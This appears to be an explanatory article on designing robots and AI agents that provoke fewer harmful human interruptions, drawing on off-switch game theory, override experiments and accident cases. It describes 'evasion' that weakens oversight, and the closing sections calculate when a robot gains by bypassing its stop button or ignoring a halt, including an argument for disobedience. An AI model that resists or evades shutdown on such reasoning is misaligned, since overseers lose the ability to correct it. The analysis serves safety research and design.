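# Designing autonomous systems that avoid provoking harmful human interruptions

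## Harmful interruptions and the concepts needed to study them

People who supervise robots and software agents can usually stop, override or take over from them. Most of the time this is a safeguard, but a supervisor will sometimes stop a system that was doing its job well, or stop a faulty one at a moment when stopping makes matters worse. Research on harmful interruptions asks how to design autonomous systems that provoke fewer such stops without making people less likely to step in when something has gone wrong. It draws mostly on robotics and on the part of AI safety concerned with off switches.

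A hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward by one of two routes. Route A is a narrow service corridor that leads straight towards the top of a staircase and turns just before it. This route is fast, and the robot's brakes and sensors make it safe, but to a nurse at the far end the heavy machine looks as if it is about to go down the stairs. Route B is longer and follows the main corridor, where the robot moves at walking pace, as everyone expects of a delivery robot. If the nurse presses the stop button while the robot is halfway along route A, it stops where the corridor is too narrow for a bed to get past.

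*Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a "Blockage Problem" in hospital corridors wide enough for only one traveller. When a robot and a person meet, one of them has to go back. The planner makes the robot reverse out, wait at the side and resume once the person has passed. A halted robot can't do this, so it stays in the way. However, when someone keeps walking towards the robot, perhaps looking at a phone, the paper treats a stop in the corridor as satisfactory because the alternative is a collision.

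An interruption is any human act that stops, overrides or takes over from a system while it is working. A halt stops the system, as an off switch does. In a takeover, the person takes over the system's work, and the later return of control is a handback. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two takeovers of a self-driving car: the owner takes the controls because the car is going too fast in snow, and a child switches it to manual by accident. An interruption is harmful when the outcome is worse than if the system had carried on. Harm is much harder to count than interruptions because nobody can observe what would have happened without the interruption.

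### Four cases and two rates

A delivery is sound if it would have ended well without anyone touching the robot, and faulty otherwise. The nurse either interrupts the robot or leaves it alone, so every delivery falls into one of four categories. The figures here are invented and cover 1,000 deliveries, 50 of them faulty.

| | Nurse interrupts | Nurse leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sound run (950) | False alarm: 95 | Undisturbed delivery: 855 |
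| Faulty run (50) | Detected fault: 40 | Missed fault: 10 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that a person interrupts (95 of 950, or 10%). The detection rate is the share of faulty runs that a person interrupts (40 of 50, or 80%). It is easy to confuse these with shares of interruptions. Because faults are rare, 95 of the nurse's 135 interruptions were false alarms, about 70%. Nurses are fairly good judges of robots, but a manager who reads only the log of stops might conclude that they are poor ones.

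The total number of interruptions is also a poor guide. If a software update reduces it from 135 to 115, there might be twenty fewer false alarms, or the nurse might be missing twenty more faults. The aim therefore has to include both rates, with fewer false alarms and no drop in detection.

Missing a fault can be fatal. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and the man died ten days later.

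*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls a person *vigilant* if they ask for a shutdown whenever, given the information they have, letting the system proceed has a lower expected value than shutting it down. A vigilant person can still miss a fault that has no outward sign. The definition also sets no limit on false alarms, so a nurse who halts every robot she sees is vigilant even if her ward gets no medicines as a result.

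### Wrong to stop, or right to stop but badly

The obvious source of harm is a false alarm, as when the nurse halts a robot that would have turned at the stairs and only blocks the corridor. A justified halt can also do harm because of where or how the robot stops. Suppose the robot has picked up another ward's medicines, so the nurse is right to halt it. She may press the button in the narrowest stretch of the corridor, a few metres before an alcove, or the halt may lock the wheels so that nobody can push the robot aside.

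Engineers were dealing with badly timed and badly executed stops long before AI, and Perez collects their solutions. An escalator with a "glide stop" normally slows to a halt within 60 inches so that riders aren't thrown forward; an emergency stop is immediate and can injure them. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control.

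The state a halt leaves the machine in also matters. In July 2013, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters cut the locomotive's fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off its electrical breakers, which was a reasonable response to an engine fire. But this left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and their pressure leaked away. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

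Software agents leave different things unfinished when they are halted. They may already have scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and Perez points out that a clean stop has to close each of these. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define interruptibility broadly enough to cover them: people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. They also want a graded range of interventions, from throttling and pausing to full termination.

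False alarms and harmful interruptions therefore overlap but are not the same. A needless ten-second pause in the wide corridor of route B does almost no harm, while a justified halt can do great damage. Making the robot's behavior easier to understand helps when a nurse misreads it, but when the nurse reads it correctly, the remedy is to ensure that the robot halts somewhere harmless. Route A has both problems because it prompts mistaken stops in a place where any stop is harmful.

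### Writing the robot's problem down

To compare the routes properly, a designer needs some terms from the theory of step-by-step decisions. A *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, what it carries and who is in the corridor. In each state the robot can take certain actions, such as going on, slowing down or turning back. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. For example, it could be slightly negative for every minute, positive for a delivery and very negative for a blocked corridor.

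The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward if the robot follows its policy. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from the value of taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards, written Q. At the fork in the route, the designer can use Q to compare taking A now with taking B now.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The simplest way to include the nurse is to assign a probability that the robot's next state on route A is "halted in the corridor", much as one would for a locked door. That may be enough for choosing a route, but it ignores the fact that the nurse pressing the button, unlike a locked door, is evidence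 that the robot was making a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) bases its analysis of off switches on that difference.

An MDP also assumes that the robot can observe the entire state. But the robot can't observe how much the nurse trusts it or whether she has watched it make the turn before, and both affect what she will do. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, allows parts of the state to be hidden. The robot gets only observations that hint at the hidden parts, such as the nurse stepping back or reaching out a hand. It acts on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possibility for the hidden parts, and revises that belief as observations come in. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the MDP as the special case in which nothing is hidden.

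Designers differ over what to put in the hidden part. Milli and colleagues put the person's preferences there. She knows how to score outcomes, and the robot has to work that out from her orders. In the hospital, trust is the more pressing unknown. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is at a given task, so a nurse might rightly trust the robot in the corridor but not in the lift.

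### Modelling the person

To foresee an interruption, the system needs a *human model*, a model of how a person decides whether to interrupt. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) illustrates this with a household robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The person watching is likely to step in because she predicts that the robot will hit the jar and break it. If the jar is plastic, she is less likely to step in. Her decision depends on how bad the result would be, how much effort it takes to step in, and her *mental model* of the robot, which is what she believes it can do and will do next.

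In their set-up, the person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, as does the nurse on route A. She presses the button because she wrongly predicts a fall.

Even with a good estimate of what the nurse thinks, a designer can't be sure what she will do. The standard device is the *softmax rule*, also known as the Boltzmann rule: people choose better-looking options more often, but not always. With two options, letting the robot go on or stopping it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write it as

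P(let it go on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where U is how much better going on is than stopping, and β is the amount of noise in the choice. Set β to 1. If going on is better by 2, the nurse lets the robot pass about 88% of the time and stops it the other 12%. If the options are level, she is as likely to do one as the other. Raise β to 2, and the 12% becomes 27%. As β approaches zero she always takes the better option, and as it grows without limit she chooses at random. (In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and some other work β runs the opposite way, with zero meaning random.)

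To apply this to route A, U has to be the value of letting the robot continue as the nurse sees it, given her mental model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead define U as the actual value to the person, so the person in their model errs mostly when little is at stake. The nurse stops the robot when continuing is worth a lot, because she believes otherwise. Raising β would reproduce her stops, but only by modeling her as erratic in every corridor, when she is mistaken about only one.

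The rule comes from Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, as *LESS is More* (2020) explains, and it also handles near-duplicate options badly. If the nurse is given a second, identical stop button and all three options look equally good, the predicted chance of a stop rises from a half to two thirds. Researchers have proposed extensions that group similar options together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a separate lapse rate for choices that have nothing to do with value, which in a hospital would cover a porter accidentally leaning on the button. It also warns against treating the rule as a description of the actual decision process, because imperfect reasoning can produce the softmax pattern even when the decision-maker does no such calculation.

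### Three ways to be interrupted less

A robot that staff stop too often can reduce the interruptions by choosing a more *explicable* plan, meaning one closer to what people expect, such as taking a different route or slowing down well before the stairs. It can also truthfully tell people what it is about to do, for example by announcing a left turn on a screen or by voice. A third way is *evasion*, which means weakening people's ability to notice and stop faults, as when the robot travels while the corridor is empty or mutes its warning tone.

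Changing the system's behaviour and giving the nurse truthful information are good ways to reduce interruptions because they can remove the reasons for mistaken stops without making her less able to catch a real fault. Carey and Everitt argue that the more a person knows about what the system will do, the fewer shutdowns she needs to request to remain vigilant. Evasion also reduces the number of stops, but by letting real faults continue. Perez gives the human example of Washington's transit authority, which did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

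Evasion does not require concealment or bad intentions. Carey and Everitt note that a system can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person leaves it running. A robot that carries the ward's only supply of insulin would be an example. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that human error alone can give a helpful system a reason to withhold information.

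Some safety researchers would be uneasy about route B as well. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which includes a test where an agent can use a button to disable its interruption, holds that an agent should neither seek nor avoid interruptions. Taken literally, that forbids the robot from choosing a route because the nurse is less likely to stop it there. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more permissive. It says that in specified circumstances an agent should not try to prevent shutdown requests, but it does not forbid causing them, because an agent heading for catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

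The permissive version suits the hospital better, with faulty runs as the obvious circumstances to specify. But the stricter rule has some merit, because the robot often can't tell which of its runs are faulty, and if it could, it would hardly need the nurse. Route B is acceptable only if she can still see the robot there and stop it. Taking the same route at three in the morning because nobody is about is evasion. So is a smooth, reassuring manner that stays the same when the brakes are failing, because it removes a cue she relied on. To sort these cases, the designer has to find out how each action affects the detection rate, rather than look at the action alone.

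## Evidence on when human interruptions help and when they harm

A nurse who halts the robot on route A sees a stationary robot and no accident, whether or not the robot was about to fall down the stairs. To tell a rescue from a false alarm, a designer has to estimate the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the halt.

Interruptions that end badly are also hard to judge. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began moving into its lane to get round a truck. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with the state, the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change lanes to the right. A motorcyclist approaching from behind at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake.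 The car and the motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

Whether the takeover was harmful depends on what the software would have done. Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that, in simulation, the car slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody. This is plausible, since he also reported that the software was tracking the motorcyclist, whom the driver had not seen. But Waymo had an obvious interest in a result that favored its product, and TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* pointed out that the company had released no data to check it against.

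Crash statistics don't settle the matter either. Waymo's form lists the collision under "conventional mode" because the driver had control by then, so a count of crashes in self-driving mode would miss it. Studying only crashes, on the other hand, makes takeovers look more harmful than they are, because it excludes those that prevented a crash. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found that a collision immediately followed 68% of the disengagements (switches from self-driving to manual control) in its data, but all the data came from crashes.

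### Running the task onward

The most direct way to estimate what would have happened without an interruption is to simulate the run onward from that moment, as Waymo does. The main weakness of this method is that the simulator has to predict how everyone else would have behaved. In Mountain View, that included how far the car on the left would have come across and what the motorcyclist would have done when the vehicle ahead slowed. An interested party can choose assumptions about this behavior that produce the answer it wants, so a designer should settle them before looking at the incident and let outsiders rerun the simulation.

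Software agents are easier to study because a test environment can often be restored to the exact state before the interruption. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, did this with language-model agents performing household tasks in a text-based simulator. From each restored state they ran three branches: the agent continued, an expert took over, or the run ended. They define the advantage of intervention *i* in situation *h* as

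τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h)

where Q is again the value of a choice, here including the cost of intervening. A negative τ means that the intervention does harm on average.

A high risk of failure does not always mean a high τ. Among situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over to the expert was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%, because many of the tasks could no longer be rescued. The team then tested two automatic supervisors on 300 new tasks, each able to hand over to a stronger model. The supervisor that stepped in when failure looked likely did so on 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The supervisor trained on the results of past interventions stepped in on 35% of tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded.

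The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so what it would have done is often only a probability, and a single rerun can mislead. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore add a placebo. They restore an agent's run in a simulated online shop, replace one of its actions and let it continue, repeating this five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract that success rate. If the corrected version succeeds four times out of five and the original once, the correction's estimated benefit is 60 percentage points rather than 80. They discarded 40 of 143 recorded runs because the restarted agent reached the recorded outcome fewer than four times in five.

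The supervisors in the experiment were AI models, and one of the best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards was the worst at intervening live. If people are similar, how well an expert reviews recordings is weak evidence of how well that expert would supervise live.

The comparison also has to keep the goal fixed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) pairs interrupted runs of web-browsing agents with uninterrupted ones, which shows where only the uninterrupted run succeeded. But its users interrupt to add to, revise or withdraw their requests, so an agent may fail at the revised task even though the interruption was sensible. Any replay also requires an environment that can be reset, which rules out a hospital corridor and most work involving real customers.

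### Assigning override rights at random

If an organisation can't rerun the same situation with and without an override, it can randomly choose which overrides to allow and which to block. On average, the two groups then differ only in whether the override took effect.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets discounts, and its prices stand unless a manager overrides them. The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and included only the half of the overrides that a company forecast ranked least promising. For a random group of products, the company discarded the managers' changes without telling them. Sales of those products fell by 65% because the discarded changes were mostly deeper discounts, but profit rose by 237%.

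The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and the company blocked every override in the treatment group. This time, blocking had no significant effect on profit. Blocking the overrides predicted to be in the better half reduced profit, while blocking those in the worse half appeared to increase it, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The managers' overrides helped in some cases and lost money in others, and the company could partly predict which.

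*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports similarly mixed results from an experiment at a car-parts retailer. Merchants' overrides of a decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. This may be because the tool has less history to learn from when a product is newer, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful.

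Random assignment's main weakness is that it is acceptable only when blocking an override can't do much damage. Zalando limited its commercial risk by starting with the overrides it expected to be bad, but a hospital should not disconnect the stop buttons on half its robots to run a trial. These trials were also short. Managers at Zalando sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and two weeks may be too short to measure the cost of unsold clothes.

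### Comparing people who override more and less

A less intrusive method is to leave everyone free to override and compare the results of people who override at different rates. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used this method to study 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could override its ratings. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Their data from after the test's introduction covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires.

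Managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher than that of others at the same location hired people who stayed 6–7% less time, or about a week less, given a median job length of 99 days. The researchers found no sign that these hires compensated by working faster.

Firms sometimes hired a passed-over applicant in a later month, which gives partial evidence of what would have happened had they hired that applicant first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, and the estimate for yellows was noisy.

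This approach is weakest where people who override more also face different cases. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined offers looks as if he ignored the test. The result held when they kept only the months with at least as many green applicants as hires, but managers' exception rates were still not random.

Courts can offer a fairer comparison. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode it 18% of the time, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The law there directs judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

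The evidence on judges who override an algorithm is also incomplete. The court learns how a person behaves if the judge releases them against the algorithm's advice, but not if she detains someone the algorithm would have released, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

Shift rotas assign judges to defendants almost at random, so judges on comparable shifts see much the same mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone, and the misconduct rate in their cases is close to what it would be if the whole group were freed. The study estimated that overall rate by extending the trend across judges to the point where everyone goes free. It then repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of people as each judge. Matching the share matters because a lenient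 judge would otherwise look like a bad predictor.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random, though the standard error of that estimate is 14 points. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everybody.

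The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, seemingly because of how they used information it lacked. They overrode it no less often than the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher after hearing that an unrelated defendant had committed a violent offence, which is one of several psychological causes of bad overrides.

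The estimates depend heavily on the near-random assignment. When the researchers instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They also had to assume that the trend across judges would extend to a judge who released everyone, and that avoiding misconduct is the right measure of a judge.

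Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that replacing the judge with the algorithm's risk score or a large language model would have made decisions less accurate, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Their trial randomised whether a judge received the algorithm's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes it as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. Both findings could be right, since they concern different tools and measure accuracy differently. Together they are a good reason not to apply the 90% figure to another court, and especially not to a hospital.

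### Interruptions that prevent harm

With software agents, it is sometimes clear that a person was right to step in. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real users' sessions with coding agents. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that describes a software project, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user halted it and repeated the request word for word. The interruption stopped an installation the user had not asked for, though nobody knows what the rest of it would have done to the machine.

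Experiments can put a number on such catches by using actions known to be faulty. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) showed people permission prompts for actions that went beyond an agent's task. In the group with a human in the loop, participants refused 142 of 238 such actions, or about 60%. That is useful protection, although two in five still got through despite a prompt that drew attention to each one. (Seeded-fault trials extend this idea to supervisors who have to notice the fault unaided.)

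Takeovers can also help an agent that is merely struggling. *ProSoftArena* (2026) compared agents working alone in a code editor with the same agents supervised by a person who could take over. For Qwen2.5-VL, now an old and weak model, success on the harder tasks rose from 6.7% to 66.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 44.6 to 12.5. A stronger model gained less. Estimates from older models may therefore overstate how much takeovers help better systems, which leave less for a person to fix.

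Usage logs can't provide these comparisons. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without asking for approval more often, so they may be interrupting when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. That would improve oversight, but more false alarms could also explain the higher rate.

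Asking people why they interrupted helps only a little in telling helpful interruptions from harmful ones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 57% reported watching their agents and stepping in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. But developers who had misread a good plan would give the same reason.

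### From overruled advice to a halted agent

Much of the best evidence concerns algorithms that give advice, which a judge or hiring manager can ignore when making the final decision. An agent, by contrast, is already acting when someone halts it. Some lessons still apply to both. In either case, we can't observe what would have happened if the human had chosen differently, and nurses probably differ from one another as much as judges do. In the bail study, the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, which is a reason not to judge nurses by how often they press the button.

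However, the cause of the mistake may be different. A judge already knows what the algorithm recommends, so any mistake she makes is about the defendant. The nurse on route A is mistaken about what the robot will do next, and telling her that it is about to turn left could correct her. Studies of advice may therefore underestimate how many bad interruptions better communication could prevent.

The bail judges, who usually decided before the hearing from a written report, also had more time than the Waymo driver, who had only moments. The collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows what can happen when people overrule automated advice in moving vehicles. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at the same altitude. Each carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend.

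*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, describes the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided. The Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its instruction while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. They collided 36 seconds after TCAS first instructed the Boeing to descend, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

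In this case, it is unusually clear what would have happened without the interruption. TCAS had directed the planes to move in opposite directions, and the Boeing was already descending, so the gap should have widened if the Tupolev had climbed. The controller's instruction overrode the Tupolev's part of this coordinated manoeuvre while the Boeing continued with its own. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent to him only 13 seconds before impact. BFU found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew were not simply careless. It also criticised the air navigation company for leaving one controller to work alone at night. Two hospital robots that have coordinated which of them will reverse out of a corridor could face a small version of the same problem if a nurse halts one.

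Overruling advice usually replaces one complete decision with another, while a halt can leave a task half done. *DeskCraft* (2026) tests agents on professional desktop software. The two models it examined did better when users gave them specific corrections than when users interrupted their work midway. *DeskCraft* attributes this to the models' difficulty in keeping track of what they had already done and repairing the plan. Studies of hiring or bail decisions don't involve this problem, so they can understate the harm of a halt.

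Average results can also understate the value of interruptions. The hiring, bail and pricing studies average over thousands of ordinary decisions, but a stop button exists mainly for rare and serious faults. Suppose each false alarm delays a ward by ten minutes and one halt in a thousand prevents a patient's death. Most of the nurse's interruptions would then be harmful by the definition used here, but the hospital would still be much better off with her than without her. To measure this, a designer has to record how much each interruption helped or harmed, and observe for long enough to include the rare faults.

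## Obeying a halt and being safe to stop

The designer has to decide in advance whether the system will always obey its stop button and what condition the system will be in afterwards. Obeying makes the result worse when the person is wrong to stop it, so a system built purely to get good results for people can have a reason to bypass the button. A small game between a person and a robot shows when that happens.

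### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a game in which a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, and stopping is worth zero. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to allow or stop it. Its only goal is to do what is best for her, so their interests don't conflict.

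A robot that doesn't wait should act if the average value of U, written E[U], is positive, and should otherwise switch itself off. That policy is worth max(E[U], 0). Now suppose the robot waits and the person is rational, in the sense that she allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. She gets U when it is positive and zero when it is negative, which on average is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from leaving the decision to her is

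E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and zero. The gain is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is already 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but it is worth only 40.5, compared with 40 for booking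 without asking.

The result holds only if the person's choice is connected to U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, a robot that expected a good outcome would only lose by exposing itself to the storm.

### What can go wrong even with a rational person

Neth points out that the assistant might misread Alice's answer, for instance over a noisy line. In the second version of the hotel example, if the assistant hears "yes" as "no" or "no" as "yes" with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. An error rate of 1.3% is then enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

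He also questions whether AI agents will always value learning what people want. The off-switch result resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse information in some situations, but this doesn't show that such situations are common, and misheard answers are probably a more pressing problem for someone building a hospital robot.

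Even when nobody mishears anything, a rational person may lack information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

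| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The average payoff across both versions is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user loses her chance to stop legacy code on version 2.0, but gains 3 from legacy code on version 1.0, where she would have refused.

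Garber and colleagues show that an obvious remedy, giving the user more information, can make the assistant defer to her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits under the best joint plan if the user can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also make it defer less often.

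The problem goes away if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, because there is then an optimal plan in which it always waits. For the hospital robot, this is a reason to show the nurse everything relevant to the halt, such as its brake readings and its next turn. But messages take time to read. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how the best strategy changes when sending a message carries a penalty, whereas Garber and colleagues assume that it carries none.

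These examples are also a reason not to rely on optimisation alone to keep a system obedient. In the file game, the plan that bypasses the user has the higher payoff. A designer who wants the user to have the final say has to make waiting a requirement and accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 7/4.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. More generally, if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. The more uncertain the robot is, the more mistakes the person can make before waiting stops being optimal.

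They make this trade-off exact for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting is

σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is the value her overrulings would lose if they were random, like the lightning. The first term is the value they add because she tends to stop worse actions more often than better ones. If she stops good actions more often than bad ones, so that the average slope is negative, waiting for her can never be better than the robot deciding by itself.

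Making a robot less certain can make it more likely to obey, but also makes it less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more possible actions.

The formula assumes a bell curve, and their simulations use the softmax rule, which doesn't fit the nurse on route A. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any beliefs and any pattern of error. In their analysis, the advantage of waiting over acting comes down to

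p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × G

where p is the probability that the action is bad, L is the average loss if it is bad, and G is the average gain if it is good. The other two quantities are the detection rate, d, and the false-alarm rate, f. If the result is negative, the robot does better for the person by acting without her permission.

In the hospital, a halt has negative value because a stationary robot blocks the corridor. Suppose route A has a 10% chance of a fault that the robot's diagnostics miss, such as a worn brake that the nurse can hear grinding. A run without a fault is worth 10, a run with one is worth −20, and a halted run is worth −4, compared with zero if the robot never sets out. Without a stop button, route A is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average.

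If the nurse has a stop button, she halts 90% of faulty runs and, because the robot seems to be heading for the stairs, 40% of sound ones. Halting a faulty run raises its value from −20 to −4, a gain of 16, so these halts add an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 16 = 1.44 per run. Halting a sound run lowers its value from 10 to −4, a loss of 14, so these halts subtract an average of 0.9 × 0.4 × 14 = 5.04 per run. The button therefore lowers the route's value by 5.04 − 1.44 = 3.6, from 7 to 3.4.

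| Nurse's behaviour on route A | Gain from detected faults | Loss from false alarms | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 0.9, false alarms 0.4 | 1.44 | 5.04 | −3.60 |
| Detection 1.0, false alarms 0.4 | 1.60 | 5.04 | −3.44 |
| Detection 0.9, false alarms 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.26 | +0.18 |
| Detection 0.6, false alarms 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.26 | −0.30 |

Even perfect detection would help little, because nine in ten runs are sound and the nurse stops so many of them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 makes the button barely worth having, since it breaks even at about 0.11. The last row shows why the designer has to reduce false alarms without reducing detection. If the nurse halts fewer sound runs only because she has become reluctant to press the button, she will also miss more faults, and the benefit disappears once her detection rate falls below about 0.79.

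The figures also depend heavily on how bad a fault can be. If a faulty run were worth −60 instead of −20, the button would break even with 40% false alarms.

### Whether to ignore a mistaken halt

Obeying the button produces a net change of −3.6, so it seems the robot should ignore every press. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the nurse wrongly halts 36% of all runs and rightly halts 9%, so a press raises the probability of a fault only from 10% to 20%. After a press, carrying on is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, while stopping is worth −4.

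Milli and colleagues give a general argument for disobedience. They compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and then does whatever seems best. If the person is imperfect and the second robot's model is correct, it does better on average. It must sometimes disobey to do so, because following every order means repeating all of the person's mistakes. The worse the person's judgement, the more the second robot can eventually improve on it, although poor orders also make the person's preferences harder to learn.

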